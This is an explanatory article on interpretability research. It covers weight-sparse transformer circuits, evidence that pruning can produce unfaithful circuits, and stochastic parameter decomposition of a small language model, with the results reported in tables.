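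### Circuits that pruning can invent

Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, and that deleting only the circuit ruined its performance. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than causal scrubbing, which their circuits don't fully pass. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple.

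*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a more serious problem. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit needed about 30 nodes to get more than 95% of the cases right, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts with other uses.

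Drori also pruned a model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

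A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggested that this happens because a search in a large network can choose which nodes to delete so that the side effects cancel and leave the desired answer. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which gives smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages and may have made the problem worse. Drori blames the pruning, not sparse training itself, but the comparison of circuit sizes also depends on the pruning.

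### One weight at a time, on all the training text

Even a faithful circuit for closing strings covers very little of what a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from single weights instead of tasks. They set one MLP weight to zero, found where in a sample of the training text the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One weight in Drori's sparse model mattered around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

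To test a rule, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. This had to restore at least 75% of the weight's contribution, and switching the weight on everywhere else could restore at most 25%. The rule could apply to no more than half of all positions, and it had to keep working on ten further samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
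| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Drori, sparse, stories | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, ordinary text | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. But most nonzero weights still have no short description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes in those cases.

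### A language model with known parts

Restricting the neurons is an alternative to restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at any position. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about which passages activate it. The figure was 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and guessing gives 50%.

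They pruned circuits for 16 single prompts. For the first, "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". Fourteen of the other 15 circuits reached 95% of the model's original probability with 50 or fewer neurons. Each circuit explains only one prediction, and Drori's objection may also apply because the pruning set the other neurons to zero.

The more original use of this model is to test other methods. Its MLP output is by construction a sum of eight known vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether those methods find them. Neither a sparse autoencoder nor a transcoder recovered the vectors exactly, even though the model was built to suit both. The sparse autoencoder, the method that recovered so little of the Othello board, found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the true ones. The transcoder, which learns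 to imitate the whole MLP layer instead of only its output, reached 0.71.

### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces and does not require the model to be specially trained. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should be simple. Goodfire compares the method to Jenga, in which players remove blocks while the tower stays up.

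Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a small remainder. Each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ measures the activations along one direction, vᵢ, and writes the result along another, uᵢ. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each position in the text, as a number gᵢ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies piece i by some number between gᵢ and 1. A piece with gᵢ = 1 stays as it is, while one with gᵢ = 0 may be fully on, fully off or anywhere between. Training reduces five quantities together:

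- the change in the model's output when the multipliers are random
- the change when an adversary picks the multipliers to do as much damage as it can
- the total of the gᵢ, so that each position needs few pieces
- a further penalty on pieces that the model needs often
- the size of the remainder Δ.

The adversary is meant to prevent the kind of cheating Drori found. Without it, the method could create one piece for each training text and mark only that piece as needed. The output would be perfect with all the other pieces off, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. Such a decomposition fails when the other pieces can be partly on, because they then interfere.

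Earlier versions of the method recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, including mechanisms in superposition, and found the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy copying task. Bushnaq and colleagues use another toy network to explain why the method penalizes frequent use. The network has 64 circuits in eight groups, and the sum of the eight circuits in each group still has the form uvᵀ, so without the penalty the method could return eight pieces instead of 64.

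### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. It appears to be the largest language model anyone has fully decomposed this way, apart from its embedding and output tables. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the method used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these are needed at each position in the text.

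When they varied the allowance eightfold in a separate test, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features whenever there was room. This is good evidence that the method finds structure in the model rather than just filling the available space.

The next table gives the model's loss with different pieces switched on, and how much of the original training would have produced the same loss.

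| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

So the pieces marked as needed leave out a good deal of what the model learned. An adversary given 20 steps to search for harmful multipliers can also still change the output moderately, and one given 320 steps destroys it. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, since an adversary can combine harmless noise in the worst possible way. The same difficulty arose in the proofs about the network that picks the largest of four numbers. The researchers have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough.

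One head in the model mostly attends to the previous token, like the first half of an induction circuit. But the pair of pieces responsible for this behaviour spans several heads in that layer, and removing the pair weakens attention to recent tokens in all of them. A single head is therefore the wrong unit for analysing this behaviour, contrary to what earlier work on attention had assumed.

### Six pieces or 150

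After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces of the model behind this prediction, first by switching off everything else. Six pieces were enough, and they have a simple interpretation. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and two recognise the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

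With only these six pieces, the probability rose to 89.5%, higher than in the full model, because the search had also removed everything that favours other words. When an adversary could switch the other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that accounted for the adversary kept 150 pieces, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 44.3%. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two main routes through these 150 pieces and did not try to explain the rest.

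They argue in their announcement that this casts doubt on the circuits that most other methods find. The same doubt applies to the small circuits in sparse models, which also come from switching off everything else. It doesn't refute the account of how the model closes strings, which Gao and colleagues checked by hand. But nobody seems to have repeated their comparison of circuit sizes with a stricter search.

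Unlike the 20 Python tasks, the decomposition covers the whole training distribution, since Bushnaq and colleagues fitted it to the same kind of text that the model learned from. It lists the model's parts for all of that text, but the explanations of how those parts work together cover only a few short prompts, for tasks such as choosing a pronoun or closing a bracket, where people already know the rule. The diagrams for those prompts show how strongly one part influences another, but they can't be used to compute the model's output.

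Editing the model is a rough test of how useful the list is so far. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one piece by hand so that emoticons would end in "o", a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had picked the task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.
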